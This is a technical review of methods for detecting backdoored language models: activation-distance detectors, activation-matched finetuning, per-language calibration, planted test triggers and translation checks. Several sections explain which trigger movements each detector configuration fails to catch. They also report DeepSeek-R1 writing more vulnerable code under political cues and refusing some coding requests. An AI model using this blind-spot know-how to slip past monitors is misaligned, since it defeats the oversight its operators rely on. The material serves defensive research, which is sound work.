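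The LessWrong post describes a more direct test on a model fine-tuned in the same way but without a backdoor. The differences were smaller overall, and the four highest-scoring groups had no obvious theme. Three of the four scored noticeably lower when the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts, so most of the result was noise. But they suspect some of the remaining high scores came from subjects missing from both the fine-tuning data and the matching prompts, such as debates about the greatest athlete of all time.

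Starting from a less closely related model could add to the problem. When Haselhorst and colleagues matched a Llama model to two of the backdoored Qwen models, the trigger scores fell from +10.4 and +7.7 to +3.0 and +4.0. The two families tokenize text differently and were trained on different data, so they may also differ more on some languages than on others.

The opposite failure occurs when the reference also learns the backdoor, because it then no longer differs from the suspect when the trigger appears. Haselhorst's model card *AMF* reports this for a smaller version of the Harry Potter model. It suggests that the smaller model's shallow layers, or its tendency to react to the wrong prompts, may have made the behaviour easier to copy.

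### What each method needs

| | Functional attribution | Activation-matched finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 313 trusted inputs for comparison and 4,096 for sampling | About 10,000 ordinary prompts |
| Second model | Not needed | A clean model, preferably from the same family |
| Preparation | Little beyond collecting trusted inputs | Fine-tuning a full model for each suspect |
| Cost per input | About 1,000 passes through altered copies of the model | One pass through each of two models |
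| When the score is available | After the model has responded | Before the model responds |
| Tests on harmless unfamiliar inputs | Images | English prompt groups |

Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using an H100 data-centre chip. Checking a million messages a day with the Llama model would take about 300 of these chips running continuously. On images, 250 rounds of altered weights worked nearly as well as 1,750, so the method may need less computation.

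Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector first, because it takes little compute, and using functional attribution only to confirm its alarms. In the earlier example with 2% Swahili traffic, the distance detector raised 29,480 alarms per million messages. Checking only those would take about nine chips. This would work well if functional attribution classified harmless Swahili as normal. If it didn't, the service would run the second check and still have about 20,000 false alarms on Swahili messages.

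Activation-matched finetuning takes much less compute per message, but the operator must keep a second model running and train a new reference whenever the suspect model changes. It also depends on the clean model actually being clean, because there may be no difference to find if both models share a backdoor or process a topic in the same biased way.

### A control for unfamiliar language

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show how to separate a backdoor from other effects of fine-tuning. They trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for trigger words in the directions that fine-tuning changed, ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The method had found a word that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether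 or not that word activated a backdoor.

A similar experiment could test activation-matched finetuning on Swahili:

1. Fine-tune two copies of a model on the same English prompts, some of which contain a trigger. Teach one copy a hidden response to the trigger and the other to answer normally.
2. Train two references for each copy, one matched on English prompts only and the other on the same number of prompts in English and Swahili.
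3. Score translated pairs of harmless prompts, each with the real trigger and with a matched fake one.

If harmless Swahili scores high on the copy without a backdoor, but only with the English-only reference, Swahili's absence from the reference is causing the false alarms. If the real trigger also scores high on that copy, the method is reacting to the words used in fine-tuning. A third copy with harmless extra training in Swahili would show whether new abilities also cause alarms.

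The same prompts would work for testing functional attribution, with two trusted sets, one English-only and one mixed, replacing the two references. The test should also include harmless requests for the backdoor's usual response, because otherwise an unusual answer could be mistaken for an unusual computation.

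## Separate reference sets and whitening for each language or domain

An operator whose detector flags harmless Swahili can collect some harmless Swahili examples and use them in one of four ways:

- **Pooling** adds the examples to the existing reference set and computes one mean and one covariance matrix from everything.
- **Separate means** give Swahili its own average, but all languages share one covariance matrix.
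- **Separate means and covariances** also give Swahili its own whitening.
- **Separate thresholds** keep the English mean and covariance and change only the score at which a Swahili input sets off the alarm.

A stratum is a group of inputs, such as a language or a domain, that has its own statistics or threshold. The four remedies need different amounts of data and let different triggers through.

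### What 20 Swahili conversations did

Feng and colleagues tried pooling by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set. This cut the false positive rate on 500 Swahili test conversations from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

In the earlier example of a service with 2% Swahili traffic, this would reduce the alarms per million messages from 29,480 to 11,320. Swahili speakers would still set off the alarm nearly eight times as often as everyone else. The unchanged recall suggests the detector still catches unsafe English conversations as well as before, but MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the detector became worse at catching those.

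The effect is surprisingly large for so few examples. The original reference set was the safe part of 85,164 training conversations, so 20 more would probably make up well under 0.1% of it. Feng and colleagues don't say whether each Swahili conversation counted once or received extra weight. The documentation for MOOD Bench, their released software, describes fitting a single Gaussian to safe conversations and doesn't mention weights. Some algebra helps show whether equal weighting could explain the result.

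### How pooling changes the score

Suppose that Swahili makes up a share p of the pooled reference set and that its centre lies δ away from the mean of the rest. Let Σ be the covariance within each group, which we assume is the same for both. Before pooling, the Swahili centre has a squared Mahalanobis distance of a = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Pooling then changes two things:

1. The mean moves a fraction p of the way towards Swahili, so the Swahili centre is now only (1 − p)δ away.
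2. The covariance becomes Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, because the gap between the groups now counts as normal variation.

Inverting the new covariance with the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new score of the Swahili centre:

D² = (1 − p)² a / (1 + p(1 − p)a)

This is never more than (1 − p)/p, however large a becomes. The centre of a stratum with a 10% share therefore scores at most 9, no matter how far it lies from everything else.

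Take a = 100 and the threshold of 9.21 from the earlier two-direction examples. The last column of this table shows the score of a point halfway between the two centres:

| Swahili share of the reference set | Swahili centre | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 25 |
| 1% | 49.3 | 12.1 |
| 2% | 32.4 | 7.8 |
| 5% | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 1.6 |

The Swahili centre falls below the threshold at a share of about 9%, but the point halfway between the languages is below it by 2%. At shares from 2% to about 9%, the detector therefore accepts the empty space between the languages while still flagging Swahili. Even at 10%, it reliably accepts only inputs near the Swahili centre. If Swahili inputs vary around their centre as much as English ones do, about 45% of them still score above 9.21.

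With more dimensions, a language can make up a smaller share of the reference set and still avoid most false alarms, because the threshold is further above the average score. For Gaussian activations with 4,096 numbers, the average score (the squared distance) is 4,096, and 1% of inputs score above about 4,309. If Swahili makes up 1% of the reference set, its difference from the other text adds at most 99 to the average Swahili score, so at most about a tenth of Swahili inputs would be flagged.

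If every conversation counted equally, the share in MOOD was much smaller than that. Equal weighting could still explain the result if Swahili originally lay very far from English. Typical distances in MOOD run from 50 to 100. For example, safe English conversations might average 75 and Swahili conversations 110, with a threshold of 100. Their squared distances would then differ by about 6,500. The Swahili share would be smallest if all 85,164 training conversations were safe. Even then, adding 20 Swahili conversations would lower the typical Swahili distance to about 91, which is below the threshold. If the difference were only 420, as in the earlier Gaussian example, the same 20 conversations would remove less than a tenth of it.

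So special weighting isn't needed to explain the result, though it remains possible. The result also doesn't show that 20 examples would be enough for another language or detector. With the same detector, a language further from English would need a larger share. A detector whose scores for harmless inputs vary less would also need a larger share, because its threshold leaves less room above the average.

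### The cost of pooling

Pooling makes the detector less sensitive along the line between English and Swahili. With a = 100 and a 10% share, pooling makes the variance along that line ten times as large, so a movement along it adds a tenth as much to the squared distance. If a trigger moves an English input halfway to the Swahili cluster, the input scores 1.6 and passes, whereas it would score 25 under the statistics of either language alone.

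Directions unrelated to the language difference keep their original variance. This may be why average recall in MOOD didn't fall, since there is no obvious reason why the failures it measures, such as jailbreaks and flattery, would move activations towards Swahili.

The damage grows with the number of languages. Each new language that lies in a different direction stretches the pooled Gaussian in that direction, and the detector also starts to accept mixtures of languages that nobody writes. Fifty languages would stretch it in up to 49 directions. That is a small part of a 4,096-dimensional space, but it could be important for detecting a backdoor that switches the output language.

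### Separate means with a shared covariance

The detector can subtract each language's own mean before computing the covariance, so that the covariance doesn't include the gap between languages. It then measures an input's distance from each language's mean, using the same whitening for all of them. In the example, both centres score 0 and the point halfway between them scores 25.

This is the standard form of the Mahalanobis detector for classifiers, with one mean for each class, and pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* implements it. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a small safety classifier based on GPT-2. It computes one mean for safe prompts and another for unsafe ones, with a shared covariance, and treats a prompt as unfamiliar if it is far from both. In tests on kinds of jailbreak that were new to the classifier, the detector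 caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. The test provides little evidence about languages because it grouped prompts by safety, but the same formula can be used with any set of groups.

The main advantage is that a new language needs only enough data to estimate a mean, because the thousands of English examples still supply most of the covariance. But a small sample estimates the mean poorly. The squared distance between an average of n examples and the true centre is about d/n, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 20 examples, that is about 205. Harmless Swahili inputs would then have an average squared distance of 4,301, just below the 1% threshold of 4,309, and the detector would flag nearly half of them. With 200 examples, it would flag about 2%.

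Real distances often vary more than this Gaussian model allows. In MOOD, for example, an extra 205 in the squared distance would matter much less.

A shared covariance also assumes that activations in every language form a cloud of the same shape, but *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* gives reason to doubt this. If Swahili activations varied just 10% more than English ones in every direction, about 98% of harmless Swahili inputs would exceed the English threshold, even with a perfect estimate of the mean. If they varied 10% less, there would be almost no false alarms, but a trigger in a Swahili message would have to add about three times as much to the squared distance to be caught. Giving Swahili its own threshold corrects for either difference.

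### Separate covariances

Full separation gives each language or domain its own mean and whitening, so the detector can treat the same shift in activations as ordinary in Swahili and strange in English. This needs far more data, because each whitening has to be estimated from that group's examples alone. Twenty examples vary in at most 19 of the 4,096 directions, which leaves the variance in the remaining directions unmeasured.

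A natural compromise is to shrink each stratum's covariance towards the shared one:

Σ_Swahili = (1 − α) S + α Σ_shared

Here S is the covariance of the Swahili examples alone, and α is close to 1 when there are few of them. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* proposes a more formal version of this idea, a mixture of Gaussians with hierarchical priors. Such priors treat the groups as variations on a common pattern, so estimates for groups with little data can also use data from the other groups.

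Reducing the number of dimensions also helps. The fingerprinting detector of Min and colleagues uses only one full covariance matrix, which has at most 48 dimensions. After separate calibration on 80 examples each of clean emails and coding questions, it flagged 13% to 19% of clean inputs in those domains. This is the most direct evidence that fully separate statistics can work with a modest amount of data. The test covered two domains in English, so it doesn't show how many examples a new language would need.

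Separate covariances cause a further problem when the strata differ greatly in width. For example, suppose the English stratum is centred on 0 with a variance of 1, and the source code stratum is centred on 10 with a variance of 25. An input at 3 has a variance-scaled squared distance of 9 from English but only about 2 from code, so a detector that compares it with both would accept it as code.

### Separate thresholds

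Changing only the threshold takes the least work because the operator doesn't refit the detector. In the two-direction example, harmless Swahili inputs score around 100 under the English statistics, and a threshold of about 153 would limit false alarms on them to 1%.

Unfortunately, the distance from English now dominates the score. Suppose that a trigger moves a Swahili input 4 units at right angles to the language difference:

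| Remedy | Swahili centre | Same input with the trigger | Threshold for Swahili | Trigger caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 116 | 9.21 | Yes, along with harmless Swahili |
| Pooling, 10% share | 8.1 | 24.1 | 9.21 | Yes |
| Separate means | 0 | 16 | 9.21 | Yes |
| Separate threshold only | 100 | 116 | 153 | No |

Separate covariances would give the same scores as separate means here, because both clouds have the same shape. With only a separate threshold, the detector would catch the trigger only if it moved the input more than 7 units, compared with about 3 under Swahili's own statistics. A trigger that moved the input towards English would lower the input's score.

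The same remedy works much better for a linear probe, because a constant language offset shifts all of its scores equally. A distance detector adds up squared deviations in every direction, so a large language offset also makes the scores of harmless inputs more variable. In the example, their standard deviation rises from 2 to about 20.

### Choosing a stratum for each input

All the remedies except pooling require the detector to decide which stratum an input belongs to. Yang and colleagues assign each input to the nearest cluster, which requires no labels at run time. But this method has a serious weakness for catching backdoors, because the trigger can influence which cluster is nearest.

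Suppose that a trigger moves an English input to the centre of the Swahili cluster. A detector that compares each input with the nearest cluster will measure a distance of 0 and accept the input. A detector that chooses its reference statistics by the language of the text will use the English ones, because the prompt is still in English, and the input will score 100.

Assigning messages to reference sets by their text requires a separate program that identifies the language without using the suspect model's activations, and its mistakes cause false alarms. If it labels 3% of Swahili messages as English and the detector flags 98.4% of those, the false positive rate on Swahili is about 3.9%, even if the detector flags only 1% of correctly labelled messages. Short messages and closely related languages would probably be the worst cases. A sentence that is valid in both Spanish and Portuguese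 has no single correct label.

Choosing a reference set by the language of the prompt may also not be enough. When a prompt asks in English for a Swahili translation, the model may already be preparing to write Swahili by the last token. A detector on a late layer could then receive much the same activations as if a trigger had caused the switch. Such requests need their own reference set, defined by both the prompt's language and the requested language.

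Domains are harder to separate than languages. A question about a hospital's billing software could count as medicine, finance or code. The operator has to write a rule that gives every input one label, and apply the same rule to the calibration examples as to live traffic. Otherwise the detector will compare inputs against statistics computed from a different group.

### Messages in more than one language

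If a message that mixes English and Swahili lies halfway between the two clusters, it scores 25 under either language's own statistics, and the detector flags it. With pooled statistics, it would score 1.6 and pass.

Using a separate reference set for each language means that activations in the gap between the sets are flagged. This catches English messages that a trigger has moved into the gap, but it also causes false alarms when people switch languages. Pooling the sets avoids these false alarms by accepting everything in the gap, including the triggered messages.

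A third stratum for mixed messages would be a reasonable compromise. If its examples were spread evenly along the line between the clusters, its variance along that line would be about 9.3, and no point between the two centres would score above 2.7. The detector would then be nearly as tolerant as a pooled one, but only for mixed messages. It would still score an all-English message with a trigger against the English statistics.

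One borrowed word shouldn't make a message count as mixed and move it into the more tolerant stratum, but a Swahili greeting before an English request might shift the activations enough to justify the move. An operator could measure this by adding greetings of different lengths to the same request and recording how the score changes. If the detector reads only the last token, the operator should also test the languages in both orders.

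### Conformal calibration

The operator has to set a threshold for each stratum, however the detector computes its scores. Conformal prediction can do this without assuming that the scores are Gaussian. The version that handles each group separately is called Mondrian conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review, credits it to a 2003 paper by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues.

The central idea, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets it out, is to compare a new point only with earlier points from the same group. Applied to anomaly detection, it works as follows:

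1. Fit the detector's statistics on one set of harmless examples.
2. Score n other harmless examples from the stratum.
3. Sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position k as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. Flag a new input from the stratum if its score is higher.

A harmless input then sets off the alarm with probability at most α. This guarantee requires the n calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If all n + 1 come from the same source, the new input is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it has the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1).

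This gives a minimum sample size. With 99 examples and α = 1%, k is 99, so the threshold is the highest score in the sample. With 98 examples, k is still 99, but the sample has no 99th score, so the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. With 20 examples, the lowest false-alarm rate that a finite threshold can guarantee is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

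*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) derives the same limit in a more general setting. Its method controls the average of any bounded loss in each group. The paper shows that the most permissive threshold is unavoidable when a group's sample size plus one is less than the largest possible loss divided by the target. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and the target is 1%, each group again needs at least 99 examples.

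*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out that each stratum may use a different scoring rule. An operator could therefore score Swahili text with Swahili's own mean and covariance and code with the fingerprinting detector, and both thresholds would be valid.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. With 99 examples, there is a 37% chance that the actual false-alarm rate will exceed 1%, and a 14% chance that it will exceed 2%. Gao's larger minimum of 299 examples keeps the chance of exceeding 1% below 5%. The right number of examples depends on whether the operator wants the rate to be right on average across many strata or wants to be confident about each one.

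With so few examples, one odd conversation can also set the threshold for the whole stratum. If 98 of the 99 examples score below 70 and one scores 95, the threshold is 95, and the detector misses every trigger that scores between 70 and 95. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because it limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

The guarantee holds for any rule that assigns inputs to groups, whether by text or by nearest cluster, as long as the operator fixes the rule before calibrating. An operator could therefore have a valid 1% false positive rate in every cluster and still accept every English input that a trigger has moved into the Swahili cluster.

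Small groups remain a problem. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) applied Mondrian calibration to survey answers, with 32 to 355 calibration examples per group, and found that the thresholds for small groups varied a lot. Its remedy moves each group's threshold towards the global one, more strongly for smaller groups. If an activation detector did this with a global threshold that came mostly from English, a language with 20 examples would get a threshold close to the English one, and most of its false alarms would return.

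### How many strata are practical

The amount of data needed grows with the number of languages times the number of domains. A service with 50 languages and 10 domains has 500 combinations, so 99 calibration examples for each comes to 49,500. Fitting a separate mean for each combination, with 200 examples each, would take another 100,000. Someone who reads the language also has to check that the examples are harmless, which is likely to be the hardest part for the languages that cause the most false alarms.

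An operator might save data by treating the mean for each combination of language and domain as a language offset plus a domain offset. The detector would then need about 60 sets of examples for its means instead of 500. This assumes that Swahili changes the activations for code in the same way as it does for conversation, which the operator would need to test. Each combination would still need its own calibration examples if the false positive rate had to hold for it separately.

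Not every language or domain needs its own reference set. The calibration on emails and coding questions shows that a general set of instructions can be a poor reference even within English, but the wide calibration set of Zhong and Raghunathan's detector covered academic and professional questions without special treatment. An operator could start with a few broad groups, measure the false positive rate on labelled harmless inputs from each language and domain, and split only the groups where the rate is too high.

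### A separate baseline for every prompt

The most extreme form of stratification compares each input only with earlier runs of the same prompt. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) tried this on a model's outputs instead of its activations. The monitor compared statistics of the model's responses with a baseline to look for signs that a prompt injection had changed the model's behaviour.

With one baseline for all prompts, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out data. On more realistic and varied inputs, its false positive rate was 92%. Comparing each response only with the baseline for its own prompt reduced the false positive rate to 30%, and the monitor still caught every strong attack.

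The cause is much the same as for activations. Responses to different prompts vary widely for harmless reasons, and a monitor with a global baseline flags this variation as suspicious. The 30% that remained suggests that stratification has limits, since even the responses to a single prompt vary from run to run. Adding features based on short sequences of characters helped the monitor catch weaker attacks but doubled the false positives. Features based on meaning did better, catching 75% of weak attacks with no increase in false positives. None of the feature sets caught more than 60% of attacks in which the model carried out the injected instruction without a visible trace in its response.

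Yin tested only one family of models, and a 30% false positive rate would be far too high for most services. The method also requires several clean responses to each prompt before monitoring begins. That is feasible for a fixed set of test prompts or a nightly automated task, but not for a chatbot whose users keep writing new prompts.

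## Backdoors triggered in languages and domains that a detector tolerates

Any change that reduces false alarms on Swahili makes the detector accept more of the activations that Swahili text produces. If a backdoor acts only on Swahili messages, the operator may have loosened the detector on the very inputs that activate it. An input's language can itself serve as a trigger, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). The same worry applies to source code, medicine or any other subject for which the operator loosens the detector.

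### Recall within Swahili

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily add harmless anomalies to the training data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations left MOOD's average recall unchanged, but that average doesn't cover harmful Swahili. The published examples from MOOD's seven sets of unfamiliar failures are all in English.

The change could have greatly reduced the detector's recall in Swahili. Beforehand, the detector flagged almost all harmless Swahili conversations, so it probably flagged nearly all harmful ones too, because of the language. Afterwards it flagged 7.6% of the harmless ones. If it scores harmful Swahili conversations no differently from harmless ones, its recall in Swahili is also about 7.6%, and the published average would be the same.

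Feng and colleagues could translate their unsafe conversations, as they did the safe ones, and measure recall on the translations. The important result would be how far that recall exceeds 7.6%.

The fingerprinting detector's results on Llama give some idea of how much malicious code a detector that tolerates source code might miss. After calibration on coding questions, it missed more than half of the malicious code in such questions. Those attacks were prompt injections, so recall on backdoors could be higher or lower.

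### Samples that only look harmless

Feng and colleagues say that developers should verify that flagged conversations are benign before adding them. In MOOD, this took no effort because the Swahili conversations were translations of ones already labelled safe. In a real service, somebody has to read the flagged conversations, and reading them doesn't reveal the computation that produced the model's replies.

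CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no political or other cue, and in 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. About 73% of the programs written with the Tibet cue were therefore not vulnerable. A reviewer who kept only secure code would add those samples to the reference set, along with any unusual computation that the cue had triggered.

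In a small stratum, the highest calibration score may set the threshold, so a single bad sample can raise it a lot. If that sample contains a trigger and scores near the median for triggered messages, about half of all triggered messages will pass.

Reviewers are also hardest to find for the languages that need them most, and automated review is less reliable in those languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, reports that models misclassified 19% of dialogues in Swahili and 41% in Ewe, a West African language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether social media posts described a source of stress. The model's accuracy fell from 90.3% in English to 82.3% in Swahili, although machine translation may account for some of the drop.

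Odd behaviour is also weaker evidence of a backdoor in a language that the model handles badly. Oppong and colleagues found that models often repeated themselves in low-resource languages and sometimes switched to English. One model, AfriqueQwen, copied prompts and inserted Bible verses into its Twi answers. An unrequested Bible verse in an English answer would make a reviewer suspect a trigger, but in Twi it may only reflect the model's poor command of the language.

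### What each kind of tolerance leaves visible

An operator can tolerate Swahili by raising its threshold, by pooling it with English, or by giving it separate statistics. Each choice hides different movements. Take the earlier two-direction example, with the Swahili centre 10 units from the English one and a variance of 1 in each direction within each language. Suppose that a harmless message sits at the Swahili centre. The table shows how far a trigger would have to move it to set off an alarm:

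| Way of tolerating Swahili | Away from English | Towards English | At right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold, English statistics | 2.4 units | 22.4 units | 7.3 units |
| Pooling, half the reference set in Swahili | 10.5 units | 20.5 units | 2.9 units |
| Separate Swahili statistics | 3.0 units | 3.0 units | 3.0 units |

All three methods keep false alarms on harmless Swahili at about 1% or less. If the operator only raises the threshold, the detector still detects messages that move further from English, but it is weak at detecting movement in other directions. Pooling hides most movement along the line between the two languages but leaves movement at right angles to that line visible. It has the same effect on English messages, whereas the other two methods leave detection in English unchanged if the operator assigns messages to languages by their text.

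Some backdoors may move activations towards those of English text. This probably happens, for example, if a trigger makes the model answer a Swahili question in English. A detector with a higher threshold or a pooled reference set would then be likely to miss the shift. Separate statistics for each language are the safest choice here if the operator has enough data to estimate them. With too few examples, the Swahili threshold has to rise to make up for the poor estimate, and the detector misses small movements in every direction.

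### Planting harmless test triggers

An operator can measure recall in each stratum directly by planting a trigger there:

1. Fine-tune a test copy of the model so that a chosen phrase has a harmless effect, such as adding a fixed greeting to the answer.
2. Add the phrase to ordinary prompts in the stratum, and check that it works.
3. Add matched phrases that have no effect to the same prompts.
4. Run the detector on both sets, with the tolerance it will have in service.

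Recall for that stratum is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of control prompts that it flags. The test needs much less help from people who read the language because nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

Testing recall doesn't take many prompts either. Gao's minimum of 59 examples applies to recall as well. If the detector catches all 59 triggered prompts, the operator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such prompts. Testing fifty languages this way would take 2,950 prompts.

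Step 2 matters because a miss counts against the detector only if the trigger worked. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes experiments in which backdoors learned in one or two languages also worked in others, so one planted trigger might cover several strata. But those experiments mostly used major European and Asian languages.

Good recall in one language doesn't guarantee good recall in another. In Gaperon-8B, Lasnier and colleagues found that the French and German triggers shared at least five of their ten most influential attention heads. But the outputs of the most important shared heads differed much more between the two languages than between a trigger and ordinary text in the same language. A distance detector measures those outputs, or activations that depend on them, so it could catch one trigger and miss the other.

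No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a detector's recall language by language in this way. The results of such a test would apply only to the planted triggers. Poor recall on an easy test trigger would be a clear warning, but good recall would be weaker evidence that the detector works, because a real backdoor might change the activations less.

### Comparing a message with its translation

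If a backdoor acts only in Swahili, the model should respond normally to an English translation of the same message. An operator can therefore run the model on both versions and compare the answers. This check doesn't use the detector, so loosening the detector doesn't weaken it.

Asking the same questions in different languages has revealed behaviour that depends on language. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports a similar pattern across ten topics. Chinese models made significant use of the party's framing in 24% of their English answers and 59% of their Mandarin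 answers.

However, models without any known backdoor also change with the language. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave four models 36,000 parallel prompts in English and Chinese, asking for letters, reports and other texts about political issues. This is how often the models wrote something entirely positive about a China-related issue:

| Model | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Increase |
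|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% | 9.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% | 16.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% | 23.2 points |

An alarm sensitive enough to flag DeepSeek would nearly flag GPT-4o-mini too. Averaged over all the issues, the prompt's language had a larger effect than the model's country of origin.

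A better check would ask whether the suspect model changes more than other models do. For a message x and its translation x′, the operator could compute

G(x) = d(s(x), s(x′)) − d(r(x), r(x′))

where s is the suspect model, r is a trusted model and d measures how much two answers differ. If the translation is wrong, both models receive the same wrong text, so much of that error should cancel. Differences in ability won't cancel if one model knows Swahili much better than the other.

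### False alarms from translation

Without such a baseline, the translation check can raise more false alarms than the detector it supports. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete sentences about social groups, using 4,900 pairs of English and Swahili prompts. The English and Swahili answers differed in meaning in over 55% of pairs. If the operator treated every such difference as an alarm, an alarm would raise the odds of a backdoor by a factor of at most 1.8 (1/0.55).

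Some of those differences probably have little to do with language. The prompts were open-ended, so two English wordings of the same prompt might also have produced different answers, but the experiment didn't test this. Native speakers found translation errors throughout the Swahili prompts, including an invented word for "Sikh".

GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. A backdoor that switched off refusals in Swahili could produce the same result, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to react to particular English words.

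Translation errors can create a large gap in scores even in a well-resourced language. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined a widely used set of 250 school maths problems professionally translated into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading French number formats correctly raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score also rose slightly, leaving a gap of 1.2 points.

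In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found that translation errors were associated with lower accuracy, after controlling for whether the model answered the English version correctly and for faults in the English text.

An operator can catch some translation errors by checking that the numbers match. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) used this check on nine translations of each problem. In one Chinese version, every apartment was vacant instead of eight in each of five complexes, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. The check misses errors that don't change the numerals, such as one in a German problem from the set that Peter and colleagues corrected, which offered a discount on "each additional" glass instead of every second one.

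A model can be less capable in some languages even when the translation is perfect. After the corrections, the strongest models did about equally well in all the languages, but GPT OSS 20B, a smaller open-weight model, still scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that answers also vary significantly more from run to run in lower-resource languages. The operator should therefore ask each question several times in each language, and treat a difference between languages as suspicious only if it exceeds the variation within each one.

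### Translating there and back

Another version of the check translates a message into a second language and back, then compares the model's answers to the original and the back-translated version. Both messages are in the same language, so the model's uneven ability across languages matters less. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this as a way to find poisoned examples in training data in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, using a backdoored Llama 2 and two Chinese–English datasets.

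The translation-based detector flagged between 24% and 54% of clean examples and caught between 7% and 63% of poisoned ones. In four of the six settings, it flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones. One reason is that the trigger sometimes survived translation, so the answer stayed the same, while harmless changes in wording often altered the answers to clean examples. A better translation system might reduce these false alarms, but it could also let more triggers survive.

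Translating into another language can miss a backdoor in a similar way. If the backdoor also works in English and the trigger survives translation, both answers will be abnormal and comparing them may not reveal it.

### Changing only the suspected cue

An operator who suspects that a particular phrase or topic is a trigger can test it without translation by keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. CrowdStrike did this with 50 coding tasks, adding phrases about who the code was for and where they were based. It tested 121 combinations, including one with no added phrase, and ran each prompt five times. A language model graded the code. In a sample of 85 responses, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

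The increase from 19% to 27.2% could be due to chance. Each combination produced 250 responses. If those were independent and the baseline also came from 250, a difference of 8.2 points would be about 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 cues with no effect, we would expect one or two to show an increase that large by chance. Repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent, which makes chance differences more likely. Lawfare also complained that CrowdStrike might have picked an especially bad case, since it gave the exact rate for only one very specific scenario.

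CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several cues, but its result on refusals is much stronger. In 45% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned a full answer in its reasoning and then refused.

Neither result shows that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have taught it negative associations that spread to other tasks. The comparison can show that a cue changes the model's behaviour, but explaining the change requires other evidence.

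The operator also needs a cue to test, and can reasonably look for one among the highest-scoring messages in each language or subject, even those below the alarm threshold. They can then replace one phrase at a time with a harmless phrase of the same kind, and run each version several times, to see which parts of a message the unusual behaviour depends on.
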